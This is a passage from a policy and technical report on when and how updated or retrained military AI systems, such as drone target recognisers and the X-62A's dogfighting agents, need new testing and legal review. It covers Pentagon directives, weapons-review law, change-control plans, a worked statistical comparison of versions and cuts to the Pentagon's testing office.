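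Senior review isn't required for semi-autonomous weapons, for some operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships against incoming attacks, or for weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. An update can remove an exemption. For example, if a semi-autonomous drone attacks only the truck an operator has picked, and new software lets it pick the truck itself, it becomes an autonomous weapon and needs review as one.

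The directive is vague about who first decides whether a modified weapon "substantially differs" from the approved version. The military services submit weapons for review, and a working group of Pentagon offices advises them, if asked, on whether a weapon needs it. The department requires written records when officials decide that a weapon is exempt, but not when they decide that a modified weapon is still covered by its old approval. The second decision is the most open to self-serving judgement, so a programme would benefit from recording it anyway.

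In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review. The waiver doesn't cover section 3, so an urgent update may skip review by the three officials but still needs appropriate testing.

### The manual that requires triggers, and what it leaves out

Manual 5000.101, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), applies to a wider set of military AI systems, including unarmed ones. It took effect on 9 December 2024 and requires each programme manager to write a plan for the period after fielding, including criteria that trigger new operational testing, new live-fire testing and performance reports. The programme's test strategy must also include a plan to monitor for changes in the design or environment that may call for more tests.

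The manual requires triggers but doesn't specify what they should be. One drone programme could choose a 1% change in the system's answers, another could choose 5%, and a third could rely on a committee's judgement. Some freedom is reasonable, since a mine-hunting drone and a logistics planner pose different dangers. But it makes programmes hard for outsiders to compare, and it may allow a weak trigger to satisfy the manual.

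Other provisions make these decisions easier to check. Test plans must state when, how and how often people train the models, and whether any training happens during the tests. They must also track versions of the data and models, and relate changes in performance to earlier tests. The manual calls for an independent set of test data that developers never see, which makes the assessment of a change depend less on its producer. Test organisations must also support ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode if performance becomes a problem.

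The manual concentrates on supervised learning and excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI" until test procedures for them mature. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from rewards, often in a simulator. It can produce the kind of control policies the US Air Force wants operators to be able to replace on combat drones. Generative AI produces new material such as text or images, and includes the large language models behind chatbots. The manual therefore suits a truck recogniser but leaves out some of the systems whose behaviour is hardest to predict.

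The line between what the manual covers and what it excludes is unclear. The manual instructs testers to consider hallucinations (invented or nonsensical output), which are mainly a problem in the generative models it excludes. It also calls for a description of how a system behaves as it learns from data in operation. Weapons excluded from the manual are still subject to the directive. For example, an autonomous drone trained by reinforcement learning falls under section 3.c, but its testers have less detailed instructions for meeting it.

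Triggers are also useless if nobody monitors the fielded system. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey of ten officials responsible for ten Pentagon AI projects, conducted by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage, but even three such answers are worrying because officials need monitoring to learn that an approval no longer matches the conditions.

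### The revised directive and the defence bill

President Trump ordered a revision of Directive 3000.09 on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) 90 days, until 3 September, to issue it. As of early December, the 2023 version appears to be the latest one available to the public. It is unclear whether officials will keep the "substantially differ" test or have already changed it in an unreleased document.

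The memorandum gives only general instructions for the revision, which must be consistent with its aims of faster adoption, reliable systems and accountability within the chain of command. It is also meant to prevent vendors from materially modifying military AI without the government's knowledge and approval. Standard test methods, including methods for sustaining high-security AI systems, were due for internal review within 120 days, by 3 October, and may remain classified.

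The directive must now also be reviewed every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that this puts the American policy on a fixed revision cycle for the first time since its introduction in 2012. Yearly review may help the rules keep up with the technology. A programme therefore also needs to record which edition of the directive an approval relied on, because the test for a later system update may be different.

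The definition of a weapon system could matter as much as any new testing rule. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them. CSIS wants to treat the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Retraining the recognition software in an unarmed scouting drone could then count as modifying a weapon if the drone's reports feed straight into an attack. This would close a gap, but it would also subject many more updates to weapons rules.

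Congress has been working on its own rules in the annual defence policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the version that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. That version would write the 2023 directive's review process into law and specify criteria for testing. Weapons would have to record target selection, and the department would have to keep a collection of reports on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the department would also have to report incidents and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress.

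A legal requirement would be harder for a future secretary to drop than a departmental directive. The record of near misses might also show that several small updates had together caused a problem. But the Senate version gives much of the testing role to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, and the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds, as Liang notes. A legal duty won't help much if the office lacks the people to carry it out. The House committee's version was sparer and required the Pentagon to update its own directive while considering many of the same issues.

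It is still unclear whether the Senate provisions will become law. On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released what it called negotiated text, drawing on its own bill and the one the House passed in July. The announcement doesn't mention autonomous weapons. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that both chambers released versions that day and still had differences to resolve. The House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a much narrower section on standards for networked autonomous weapons against small drones. Checking the final act will show whether the June framework became law or was dropped.

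### Britain, the Political Declaration and the UN talks

Britain's main policy is Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), on dependable AI in defence. The Ministry of Defence published it in November 2024, and it covers the governance, development and assurance of military AI throughout a system's life. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, JSP 936's standard is "appropriate human oversight". Britain's wider AI policy instead refers to "meaningful human control", achieved through human involvement that suits the context.

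Both phrases are useful for judging updates that change the operator's role. If new software removes the operator's confirmation, for example, an assessor can ask whether the remaining oversight is appropriate. The phrases help much less with a retrained recogniser that leaves the operator's role unchanged but may give the operator worse information. A British programme would need technical triggers as well as the general standard.

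The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, says states should ensure that the critical safety features of "self-learning or continuously updating" military AI have not degraded, "through processes such as monitoring". More than 50 states have endorsed the declaration, although it isn't legally binding. Its wording about safety features closely matches section 3.c of the American directive, but the directive requires testing after a change. A state could argue that monitoring alone satisfies the declaration, even though monitoring a fielded weapon may reveal a fault only after the weapon has attacked the wrong vehicle.

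The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of weapon. In 2019 its member states endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. These call for risk assessment during design, development, testing and deployment, and for legal review of new weapons. None of them specifies when a change to an existing weapon needs a new review.

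A group of government experts has since worked on a draft known as the rolling text, but had not agreed on a text as of September 2025. That month, 42 states, not including Australia, made a joint statement to the group in favour of meaningful human control, according to The Cove. The group's mandate ran to the treaty's review conference in November 2026, so a newer text may now exist. Even if states firmly agreed on human control, they would still have to work out which software updates undermine it.

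### When an update needs another weapons review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on armed conflict, is the main legal rule on weapons review. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain and Australia are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but it reviews weapons under its own policy. Its Directive 3000.09 expressly requires legal review of modifications.

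Lawyers conducting such a review ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. Retraining a drone's truck recogniser doesn't change the explosive it carries, so the answer about suffering is unlikely to change. But retraining can easily affect whether the drone distinguishes a military truck from a civilian van, so the lawyers need the new version's test results.

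Article 36 doesn't define "new". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, interprets it broadly in its non-binding 2006 guide to weapons reviews. The guide applies the duty to an existing weapon if a modification alters its function, and to a weapon modified after passing review. Taken literally, the wording about later modifications could include a corrected menu label, so states need a way to exclude trivial changes.

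A sensible rule is to require a new legal review whenever an update could change a fact that the earlier legal conclusion depended on. Suppose the first review cleared an attack drone because it operated only in open country and rarely mistook civilian vehicles for military trucks. An update that permits use in towns needs legal review, and so does one that raises the rate of those mistakes above the figure the lawyers relied on. A longer-lasting battery might also need review if the short flight time was one reason the lawyers thought the danger to civilians was limited.

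The case for repeated review is strongest when a system changes its own parameters during use. Reviewers usually assess how people expect to use a weapon and what it will do. Learning can change what it does even if nobody releases a new version, so the assessment can go out of date. In 2021 the ICRC recommended a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. If learning can take a weapon beyond any behaviour the lawyers examined, the original review is little guide to how the weapon will behave after many changes.

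The staff time required is a serious objection to repeating the full review after every update. If one review takes a lawyer and a technical specialist two weeks, monthly updates to five systems would take each of them 120 weeks a year. A state would have to hire more people or delay updates, some of which would reduce the danger to civilians. A workable alternative is for the lawyers to write down the facts their conclusion depends on. Testers can then check those facts after each update and return the weapon to the lawyers if any have changed. This saves time only if the lawyers state the facts in a form that testers can measure.

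States also object that sharing reviews could expose a weapon's weaknesses. A review showing that a recogniser fails on a certain paint pattern would help an enemy, and producers may want to protect their models and data. Article 36 doesn't require a state to publish its reviews. The need for secrecy justifies restricting who sees a review, but not skipping it, because the lawyers can hold the same security clearances as the testers. Secrecy does make it hard for the public, or an allied force borrowing the weapon, to know whether a review followed the latest update. A state could disclose the date and the version reviewed without revealing the results.

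### Approving a range of changes in advance

Regulators of civilian products have tried another way to avoid a full approval for every update. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each one, provided it follows the approved method. In its December 2024 guidance for AI devices, the agency asks for a plan that describes the modifications, sets out a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks.

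A plan for the truck recogniser might permit monthly retraining on new paint patterns, but only for vehicle types already on the target list. The protocol would specify where the new pictures may come from, how technicians label and separate them, and how they retrain the model. It would also set pass marks, such as finding at least 90% of trucks in each approved condition while making no more mistakes about civilian vehicles than the approved version. Another part would set out how technicians install the update and roll back to an earlier approved version. The assessment would cover known dangers, including the possibility that training on striped trucks causes the model to misidentify white vans.

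If an update misses a pass mark, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. A change that isn't in the plan is subject to the ordinary rules and may need a new application. The FDA also expects planned changes to keep the device within its intended use and to be specific enough to test. "Improve the recogniser as needed" would be a poor plan because nobody could tell which updates fall outside it.

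The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, which include some AI used in areas such as employment and essential services. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. For a system that continues to learn after release, a change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider had already determined it at the first assessment and included it in the technical documentation. Article 15 requires providers to address the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later learning.

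The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the FDA's plans apply to medical devices, so neither gives an armed force permission to update a weapon. The basic method could still transfer well. West and colleagues proposed a similar method for Australia, in which authorities would agree in advance what a deployed unit may change.

The American directive may already allow officials to approve a drone together with a narrow plan for retraining it, since a modified weapon needs new senior review only if it falls outside the earlier approval. Later versions that stay within the plan would arguably still be covered. This would avoid repeated senior reviews, but Section 3.c would still require tests of each change. Lawyers could examine the same plan during the weapons review and exclude any change that might alter their conclusion.

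A military scheme would need more independent review than the European model requires. Under the AI Act, many providers of high-risk systems can carry out the conformity assessment themselves. Copying this for military systems would let the producer set the range of permitted changes and then decide that its own update falls within it. The FDA's arrangement is a better model because an outside authority examines the plan for changes before the manufacturer can use it. A military test body would also need its own unseen data to check at least some of the later updates.

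War makes it harder to predict which changes a system will need. An enemy that learned a drone's change plan could choose disguises that the plan doesn't let technicians address, so parts of the plan would have to be secret. A military unit also can't confirm its system's results as easily as a hospital can.

For these reasons, a military plan should probably start with small changes to systems that advise a human, and it should expire. An authority might allow six retrainings or six months, whichever comes first, and limit how far the system can differ in total from the last fully tested version. If the enemy switches from paint to inflatable decoys after two months, the unit shouldn't treat the decoys as "new paint patterns" under the plan. The unit needs a new decision, even if the retraining takes only one night.

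## Testing the updated version against the old one

When an update could change how a system behaves, the test body has to compare the candidate (the new version awaiting approval) with the last approved version to find out what the update fixed and what it broke. The procedure below puts the cheap steps first so that a bad candidate usually fails before flight testing.

| Step | What it can show | What it can't show |
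|---|---|---|
| 1. Freeze the candidate | That all later results refer to one version | Whether that version is any good |
| 2. Record its version and data | What went into it, so that people can trace a fault later | Whether the data suited the task |
| 3. Run regression tests on safety functions | Whether those functions still work in the tested cases | Faults for which nobody wrote a test |
| 4. Compare old and new on the same cases | Which cases the update fixed and which it broke | Behaviour in cases missing from the set |
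| 5. Search for new operating states | New modes, or new moves between modes | That no rarer ones exist |
| 6. Test with trained operators | Whether people can still work with the system | Rare failures, because the trials are few |
| 7. Release to a few units | Behaviour in real use | Behaviour where other units fight |
| 8. Keep a rollback ready | That units can return to the old version | That the old version suits today's conditions |

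The rollback is last in the table, but it has to work before the first unit receives the update.

### Freezing, recording and checking the safety functions

To freeze a candidate, technicians copy its parameter file, software and settings, lock the copy and compute a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single number. If someone corrects a fault during testing, the corrected version is a new candidate and testing starts again. Testers should freeze the version that will run on the drone, including any compression for its small processor.

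The record should list the training images, their labels, the training program and its settings, but it can't replace the parameter file. The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 warns that several training runs on the same inputs may produce different models. A producer that lost the file might therefore be unable to rebuild the version that passed.

Regression tests come next. For an armed drone, they would check that it still waits for a human to confirm the target, stops when told to abort and flies home if it loses its radio link. Conventional code usually controls these functions, so the results are clear and a computer can run most of the tests. The Department of Defense's *Operational and Live Fire Test and Evaluation of Software* (2024) assigns regression testing to the software developer, with support from the government's testers. Because the developer has an interest in passing,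 the test body should rerun at least some of these tests itself. Under the same manual, faults reported from the field should inform later tests, which in practice means adding a test for each fault that earlier tests missed.

Some safety functions depend on the learned component. For example, a drone's rule against attacking ambulances protects only the ambulances that its recogniser identifies, even if the rule is coded perfectly. Testing whether the recogniser identifies ambulances takes a large set of images.

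### A worked comparison

The numbers in this example are invented. A test body has 10,000 labelled images of vehicles, each from a separate encounter. The approved recogniser names the vehicle correctly in 94% of them. Technicians retrain it on striped trucks, and the candidate scores 96%. The testers then sort the images by how each version did:

| All 10,000 images | New version right | New version wrong |
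|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,250 | 150 |
| Old version wrong | 350 | 250 |

The update corrected 350 errors and introduced 150 negative flips, a net improvement of 200 images that accounts for the entire two-point gain. Someone who saw only the two scores would not know that the update had caused new errors.

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results like these, asks whether chance could explain the difference. It ignores the 9,500 images on which both versions were right or both were wrong, because those don't favour either version. If the versions were equally good, each of the other 500 images would be as likely to be a correction as a negative flip, like the toss of a fair coin. With b negative flips and c corrections, the test statistic is

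(c − b)² / (b + c) = (350 − 150)² / 500 = 80

If the two versions were equally good, the test statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time and would almost never reach 80. The candidate is therefore better on average, at least on images like these.

The set includes 200 images of medical vehicles, which the laws of war protect from attack:

| 200 medical vehicles | New version right | New version wrong |
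|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 174 | 22 |
| Old version wrong | 2 | 2 |

Errors on medical vehicles have risen from 4 to 24, so accuracy has fallen from 98% to 88%. The same formula gives (2 − 22)² / 24, or about 16.7. With so few changed results, an exact calculation is safer. The chance that 24 tosses of a fair coin split at least as unevenly as 22 to 2, in either direction, is

2 × (1 + 24 + 276) / 2²⁴ ≈ 0.000036

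That is about 1 in 28,000. The three numbers in the bracket count the ways to get no heads, one head or two heads, and the 2 in front doubles the total to include the same results for tails. Chance is again a poor explanation, but this time the new version did worse. A plausible cause is that the retraining taught the recogniser that striped vehicles can be military trucks, and many ambulances have striped sides.

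A rule based only on average accuracy would have passed this update easily. Medical vehicles make up 2% of the images, so they barely affect the average. Even if the candidate had got all 200 of them wrong, overall accuracy would still have risen from 94% to 94.24%.

Testers should also look at which label the recogniser gave each of the 24 vehicles, because mistaking an ambulance for a military truck is much more dangerous than mistaking it for a civilian van. And they should check that the 22 negative flips come from separate encounters.

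Two people could look through all 150 negative flips in an afternoon. They would find that 22 show medical vehicles, compared with about three if the flips were spread evenly. Looking through them is worthwhile even with good statistics, because it can reveal a pattern that nobody thought to label, such as vehicles photographed against the sun.

### Setting the pass marks first

The test body should write down what counts as a pass before anyone sees the results. Otherwise the people waiting for the update can argue that 24 errors in 200 is a fair price for finding more striped trucks. It might be, for a drone that only suggests where a human should look, but that is a decision about risk and someone with the authority to accept the risk should make it in advance. For the invented recogniser, the pass marks might be:

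| Pass mark | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy at least as high as the old version's | 96% against 94% | Pass |
| Negative flips on no more than 2% of all images | 1.5% | Pass |
| No more than 6 errors on the 200 medical vehicles | 24 | Fail |

One failure blocks the release, however good the other results are.

The last pass mark is a number of errors rather than a result from McNemar's test, because the test can miss a large rise in the error rate of a small group. Suppose the set had contained only 20 medical vehicles, with two negative flips and no corrections. The error rate would have risen by ten percentage points, but the result would not be statistically significant, because two changes would go in the same direction half the time by chance, like two tosses of a fair coin. A programme that treats "no significant harm" as a pass therefore gives an advantage to developers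 who test on fewer medical vehicles. For the groups that matter most, a pass should require evidence that the update is safe. By the test-effort formula given earlier, 200 images without a negative flip would rule out a flip rate above about 1.5%, and a stricter limit would need more images.

Checking many groups makes false alarms likely. Suppose the testers divide the images into 40 groups by vehicle type, weather and terrain, and raise an alarm whenever a result has at most a 5% chance of arising by luck. If the groups are independent and the update is harmless, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. A programme that blocked every update that raised an alarm would block most harmless updates, and people would soon learn to dismiss the alarms.

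The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of groups. Each of the 40 groups would then raise an alarm only if the chance of its result was below 0.125%. The medical vehicles would still fail by a wide margin. But the stricter threshold reduces false alarms at the risk of missing more faults. For example, a group with ten negative flips and no corrections would no longer raise an alarm, because the chance of such a one-sided split is about 0.2%.

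A sensible compromise is to name a handful of critical groups in advance, give each its own strict limit and collect enough images to test it properly. Testers can screen the other groups at the 5% level and, when one fails, collect fresh images of that group and test again. For any given group, a harmless update would fail both tests at most once in 400 tries, while a real fault would probably show up again.

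### Keeping the test images from the developer

Suppose the testers send the 22 misclassified ambulance images back to the producer. The producer adds them to the training set, retrains the model and submits a new candidate, which gets all 22 right. This is weak evidence that the new candidate will recognize other ambulances, because a model can learn particular images without learning what they have in common. The testers would do better to report that the candidate fails on medical vehicles, withhold the images and let the producer find its own training examples.

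Manual 5000.101 separates four sets of data. Developers train the model on the training set and tune it using the validation set, which is drawn from the same kind of material. Developers and testers share the test set so that both can measure the trained model in the same way. The independent test set must share no items with the other three, and developers never receive it. It should contain familiar, unfamiliar and possible erroneous inputs, and may include synthetic data. The programme manager must set up a "trusted agent" with the test organisations to help develop and maintain the test data.

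A producer learns something about the independent test set from each submission, even if it is told only pass or fail, and after a dozen submissions it may have a fair idea of what the set contains. The images also go out of date as the enemy changes its vehicles. The manual requires plans to expand the independent set over time and cover more of the conditions of use. Testers also need to retire images that have leaked, because adding new images doesn't remove them.

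When the test images change, old scores can't be compared with new ones. If the approved version scored 94% on last month's set and the candidate scores 93% on this month's, the candidate may be worse or the images may be harder. The testers have to run the old version again on the new set, so they need to keep it and its hardware working.

This testing is difficult for a unit that retrains its own drones overnight, because the same few technicians may collect the images, label them, train the model and judge the result. At a minimum, they can have someone outside the team hold back part of each day's images for testing before training starts. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, has suggested a similar role. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, he wondered whether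 some soldiers could earn a special qualification to test AI at unit level, since updates could not always go back to a central facility during a war.

### From stored images to real use

A recogniser that does well on images may still change what the whole drone does. Testers can search for new operating states by running both versions through the same simulated missions, logging every state and every move between states, and comparing the logs with the list of permitted moves. Manual 5000.101 names several methods that help. Combinatorial testing works systematically through combinations of inputs, which is practical when there are few inputs. For example, ten settings with two values each make 1,024 combinations. Fuzz testing feeds in random and unexpected inputs. Differential testing compares similar implementations and treats any difference in their results as a sign of a fault. Testers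 need to apply that rule carefully to an update, because the new version is supposed to give different results from the old one for striped trucks.

Simulated missions can reveal a forbidden move but can't prove that none exists. If the drone jumps from searching to engaging once in 10,000 missions, a run of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of catching it. Testers may be able to check the conventional code that controls these moves more thoroughly with formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check a program's behaviour. The Department of Defense's guidebook on developmental testing recommends formal methods in addition to physical tests. A proof about the control code still wouldn't show that the recogniser's confidence score is right.

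Tests with trained operators show how an update affects the people using the system, which tests on stored images can't. An update may improve the recogniser but produce so many more reports that the operator stops reading them carefully. Under the manual, testers have to assess workload, whether users can predict the system's actions, and whether they notice and react to unexpected behaviour. It makes sense to include operators who know the old version well, because they will have habits that the new version may not suit. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends that programmes agree on performance measures with operators and testers early and keep revising them together. Because these trials take people, aircraft and time, there will be only dozens or perhaps hundreds of them, so a fault that appears once in 1,000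 flights will probably stay hidden.

The candidate can then go to a few units while the others keep the old version and, if the units fly similar missions, provide a comparison. The chosen units should ideally face varied conditions, since three units in the same orchard will learn much the same thing. Some drones can also run the new version alongside the old one, recording what it would have reported without showing it to anyone. If the processor can handle both, this gives a paired comparison on live images at little risk. Someone still has to check what was actually on the ground to judge which version was more accurate.

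The programme should rehearse a rollback, because the old parameter file may not work with new software, and a drone in the field may have no connection fast enough to receive it. The programme should also decide beforehand who may order a rollback and what triggers one, such as two confirmed reports of the unit marking ambulances as military trucks. A rollback also brings back the old version's faults. In the invented example, the unit would recognise ambulances again but go back to missing striped trucks.

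### Software changes on the X-62A

Tests on an experimental American fighter show how quickly a team can change learned software if it has the right protections. The X-62A, also called VISTA, is a two-seat F-16 that belongs to the US Air Force Test Pilot School. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, used it in its Air Combat Evolution programme to test AI agents, trained models that fly the aircraft. The agents learned to dogfight by trial and error in simulation, and in September 2023 one flew against a human pilot in another F-16.

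Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reported more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Lines of code are a poor measure of how much the aircraft's behaviour changed, because a single altered threshold can matter more than a thousand lines of logging. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which coordinated the changes for each flight test, said they covered the agents, the test points, the control laws, limits on the network and other on-board software.

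Colonel James Valpiani, then head of the school, said in Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) that the team uploaded software changes while the aircraft waited to take off. In the air, the crew could switch between versions of the same agent from one mock fight to the next. This allows a nearly ideal comparison of old and new versions, because the aircraft, weather and crew are the same and the fights are only a few minutes apart.

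Teams tested in simulation before live flight, first with the software alone and then with the real hardware connected, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Engineers could also check changes on the ground by using the aircraft as its own simulator. The simulations did not match flight in every respect. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, programme manager Ryan Hefron recalled that the agents consistently beat human pilots in simulations that had no rule against overloading the airframe. The team added one before the live flights. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reported no major problems in the first flights but some differences from the simulated results.

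The main protection was a separate flight control system. In Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using*, Chris Cotting, the school's research director, explains that the computers hosting the AI were completely independent of the aircraft's normal flight controls. If the AI broke any of a set of limits, the system disengaged it automatically and the aircraft went back to flying as an ordinary F-16. The early test flights checked that this worked. Engineers could then replace an agent without proving that the new one would never do anything dangerous, because the limits applied to every agent. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) flew its own agents on the X-62A, and an official it quotes credits this safety system for the team's ability to update an agent from flight data and fly it again within hours.

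Public accounts describe these protections in some detail but do not identify who approved each change or what evidence that person needed. Other programmes can therefore copy the design more easily than the approval process.

The last protection was a specially trained safety pilot in the back seat, who could shut off the AI at any moment. Accounts differ on whether anyone had to. Kohler wrote that the pilots never used the safety switch during the dogfights, and Hefron said they never had to take control in the flights leading up to them. Josh Wallin, who wrote the CNAS report, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the novel behaviours that had excited people in simulation were reasons for test pilots to "shut off the autonomy" in the air. Perhaps they mean different flights, or Hefron was counting only emergencies. Either way, Wallin's account is useful to testers, because a pilot who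 stops a test supplies a judgement that an automatic limit can't.

Tests in 2025 for a project called Have Remy gave an example of such behaviour. Students at the school and Lockheed Martin trained dozens of agents to evade simulated missiles and put the best through increasingly realistic simulations. At least five agents reached the live flights, where the crew took over once an agent had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded the safety limits. Aerospace America describes one agent that banked right and pushed the nose down to turn left, so that the crew floated out of their seats. The agents may fly well this way, but a human wingman would need to know about it.

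Unlike the X-62A, which is a test aircraft, a fielded drone has no pilot on board to shut off a bad update. According to the 2025 paper on training environments, the X-62A also lacked real-world sensors and had not faced uncooperative enemies. In *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program, expanding boundaries in flight testing*, Kohler describes work to add radar and other sensors. Until tests with such sensors are public, the record shows that a team can, within hours, change how an aircraft manoeuvres and fly it safely under supervision, but not that a recogniser retrained as quickly can tell an ambulance from a truck.

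### The 30-day aim

The computer-run steps, including the comparison on 10,000 stored images, could be finished in a night or two if the labelled images already exist. Trials with operators and a limited release take longer, probably weeks, because they depend on people and on what the units encounter. In the presentation *Test Design Policies and Practices*, Beyrodt (2023), a test design director, judged continuous operational testing of a system with AI "not executable" and instead placed regression tests of the AI in the follow-on testing after a system enters service.

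The Pentagon wants to field some updates much faster than its test stages have usually allowed. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) ordered its Chief Digital and AI Office to agree a delivery schedule with vendors so that the department can field the newest models "within 30 days of public release". Meeting that schedule is to be a primary criterion when the department buys models. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's summary for contractors, gives the same wording.

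The aim is to be able to deploy frontier models, the most advanced commercial models, such as large language models, within 30 days. It sets no deadline for retraining a drone's recogniser and doesn't require anyone to field a model that has failed its tests. But the 30 days have to cover delivery, security checks and integration as well as testing.

In his memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that military AI is a race and that the department can't work with models that are "months or years old". He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend). The memorandum lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by law. Manual 5000.101 is departmental policy, so the board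 could apparently waive parts of it.

There is a real case for updating quickly. Shanahan, who wants updates in hours and days, warned that a stale model could be worse than no AI at all. But he also said it was risky to field systems as fast as possible for fear of losing to China, because troops would discover the faults on the battlefield.

New commercial models are in some ways harder to re-validate than a recogniser. A vendor may replace the whole model, so any answer could change. It may also not disclose the training data, which leaves the record in step 2 incomplete. Testers can still compare the old and new versions, since they only need the outputs of both. But many questions for a language model have no single right answer, so people have to agree on how to score the answers before they can count negative flips. Manual 5000.101, which excludes generative AI for now, gives little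 help with this.

### The cuts to the test office

The office that oversees operational testing has also shrunk. The military services' own test organisations run most tests, while the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves test plans for major programmes and independently checks the results. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, and ended its contractor support. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) attributes the cuts to an internal review, which found redundant and non-essential functions that went beyond what the law requires and did not help the department deploy the best systems quickly. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

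The size of the cut depends on which starting count is used. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled. A defence official told DefenseScoop that the office had 82 civilians. A table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 authorised civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026, so the office has regained some of the authorised positions it lost.

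The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The cuts don't explain the whole drop, because staff told GAO that other reasons included cancelled programmes, mergers and decisions that some programmes no longer needed oversight. GAO found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff said they had more programmes to assess, some in fields they didn't know, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. The loss of a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. Much of this evidence is testimony from people with a stake in the office's size, and it doesn't identify a particular fault that got through.

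Critics in Congress want the cuts reversed. In a letter of 12 August 2026 released by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), members of the two Armed Services Committees told Hegseth that the department had supplied no analysis to justify the reorganisation. They also objected that the testing office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that the testing office had missed a congressional deadline to explain how the changes affected testing.

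A smaller office could still manage if testing became faster and more continuous. In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations along those lines to the department, including iterative testing and regular user input. It accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one. The department had not yet carried out any of them, according to the August letter.

Weapons on the "middle tier" route, which the Pentagon uses to prototype and field systems quickly, may get the least attention. According to the letter, which cites GAO, about 15 of roughly 110 such efforts were on the office's oversight list as of February 2026. Staff worried that the services could use this route to avoid some operational tests. Directive 3000.09 would still apply to an autonomous weapon developed this way, so the same office would have to direct the tests of any new operating state.

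## Limits for systems that learn during a mission

Overnight retraining leaves at least a few hours for tests, but online learning may leave none. Suppose an aircraft's receiver picks up a radar signal that matches nothing in its library. Its jammer, a transmitter that confuses or drowns out enemy signals, tries a response. The receiver checks whether the radar still seems to be tracking the aircraft, and the system adjusts its parameters and tries again. Meanwhile, the radar may be guiding a missile. Shephard Media's *Fast decisions from cognitive electronic warfare technology may be crucial* quotes Haigh's warning that unfamiliar transmitters "can be lethal in sub-minute time frames".

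When a system learns during a mission, nobody can test its new parameters before it uses them, so approval has to be based on evidence from before the mission and on limits that apply during it. Engineers also can't prepare every response in advance because, according to Haigh, a single transceiver can have more than 1,000 software-controlled settings and surprises are normal in this field.

### Validating the way a system learns

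Haigh proposes validating the learning process instead of each model it produces. Besides accuracy, testers would measure how much data and computing the system needs to learn, how fast it learns, how well it handles unexpected situations, whether its performance holds up over time and whether it can detect when its output is uncertain.

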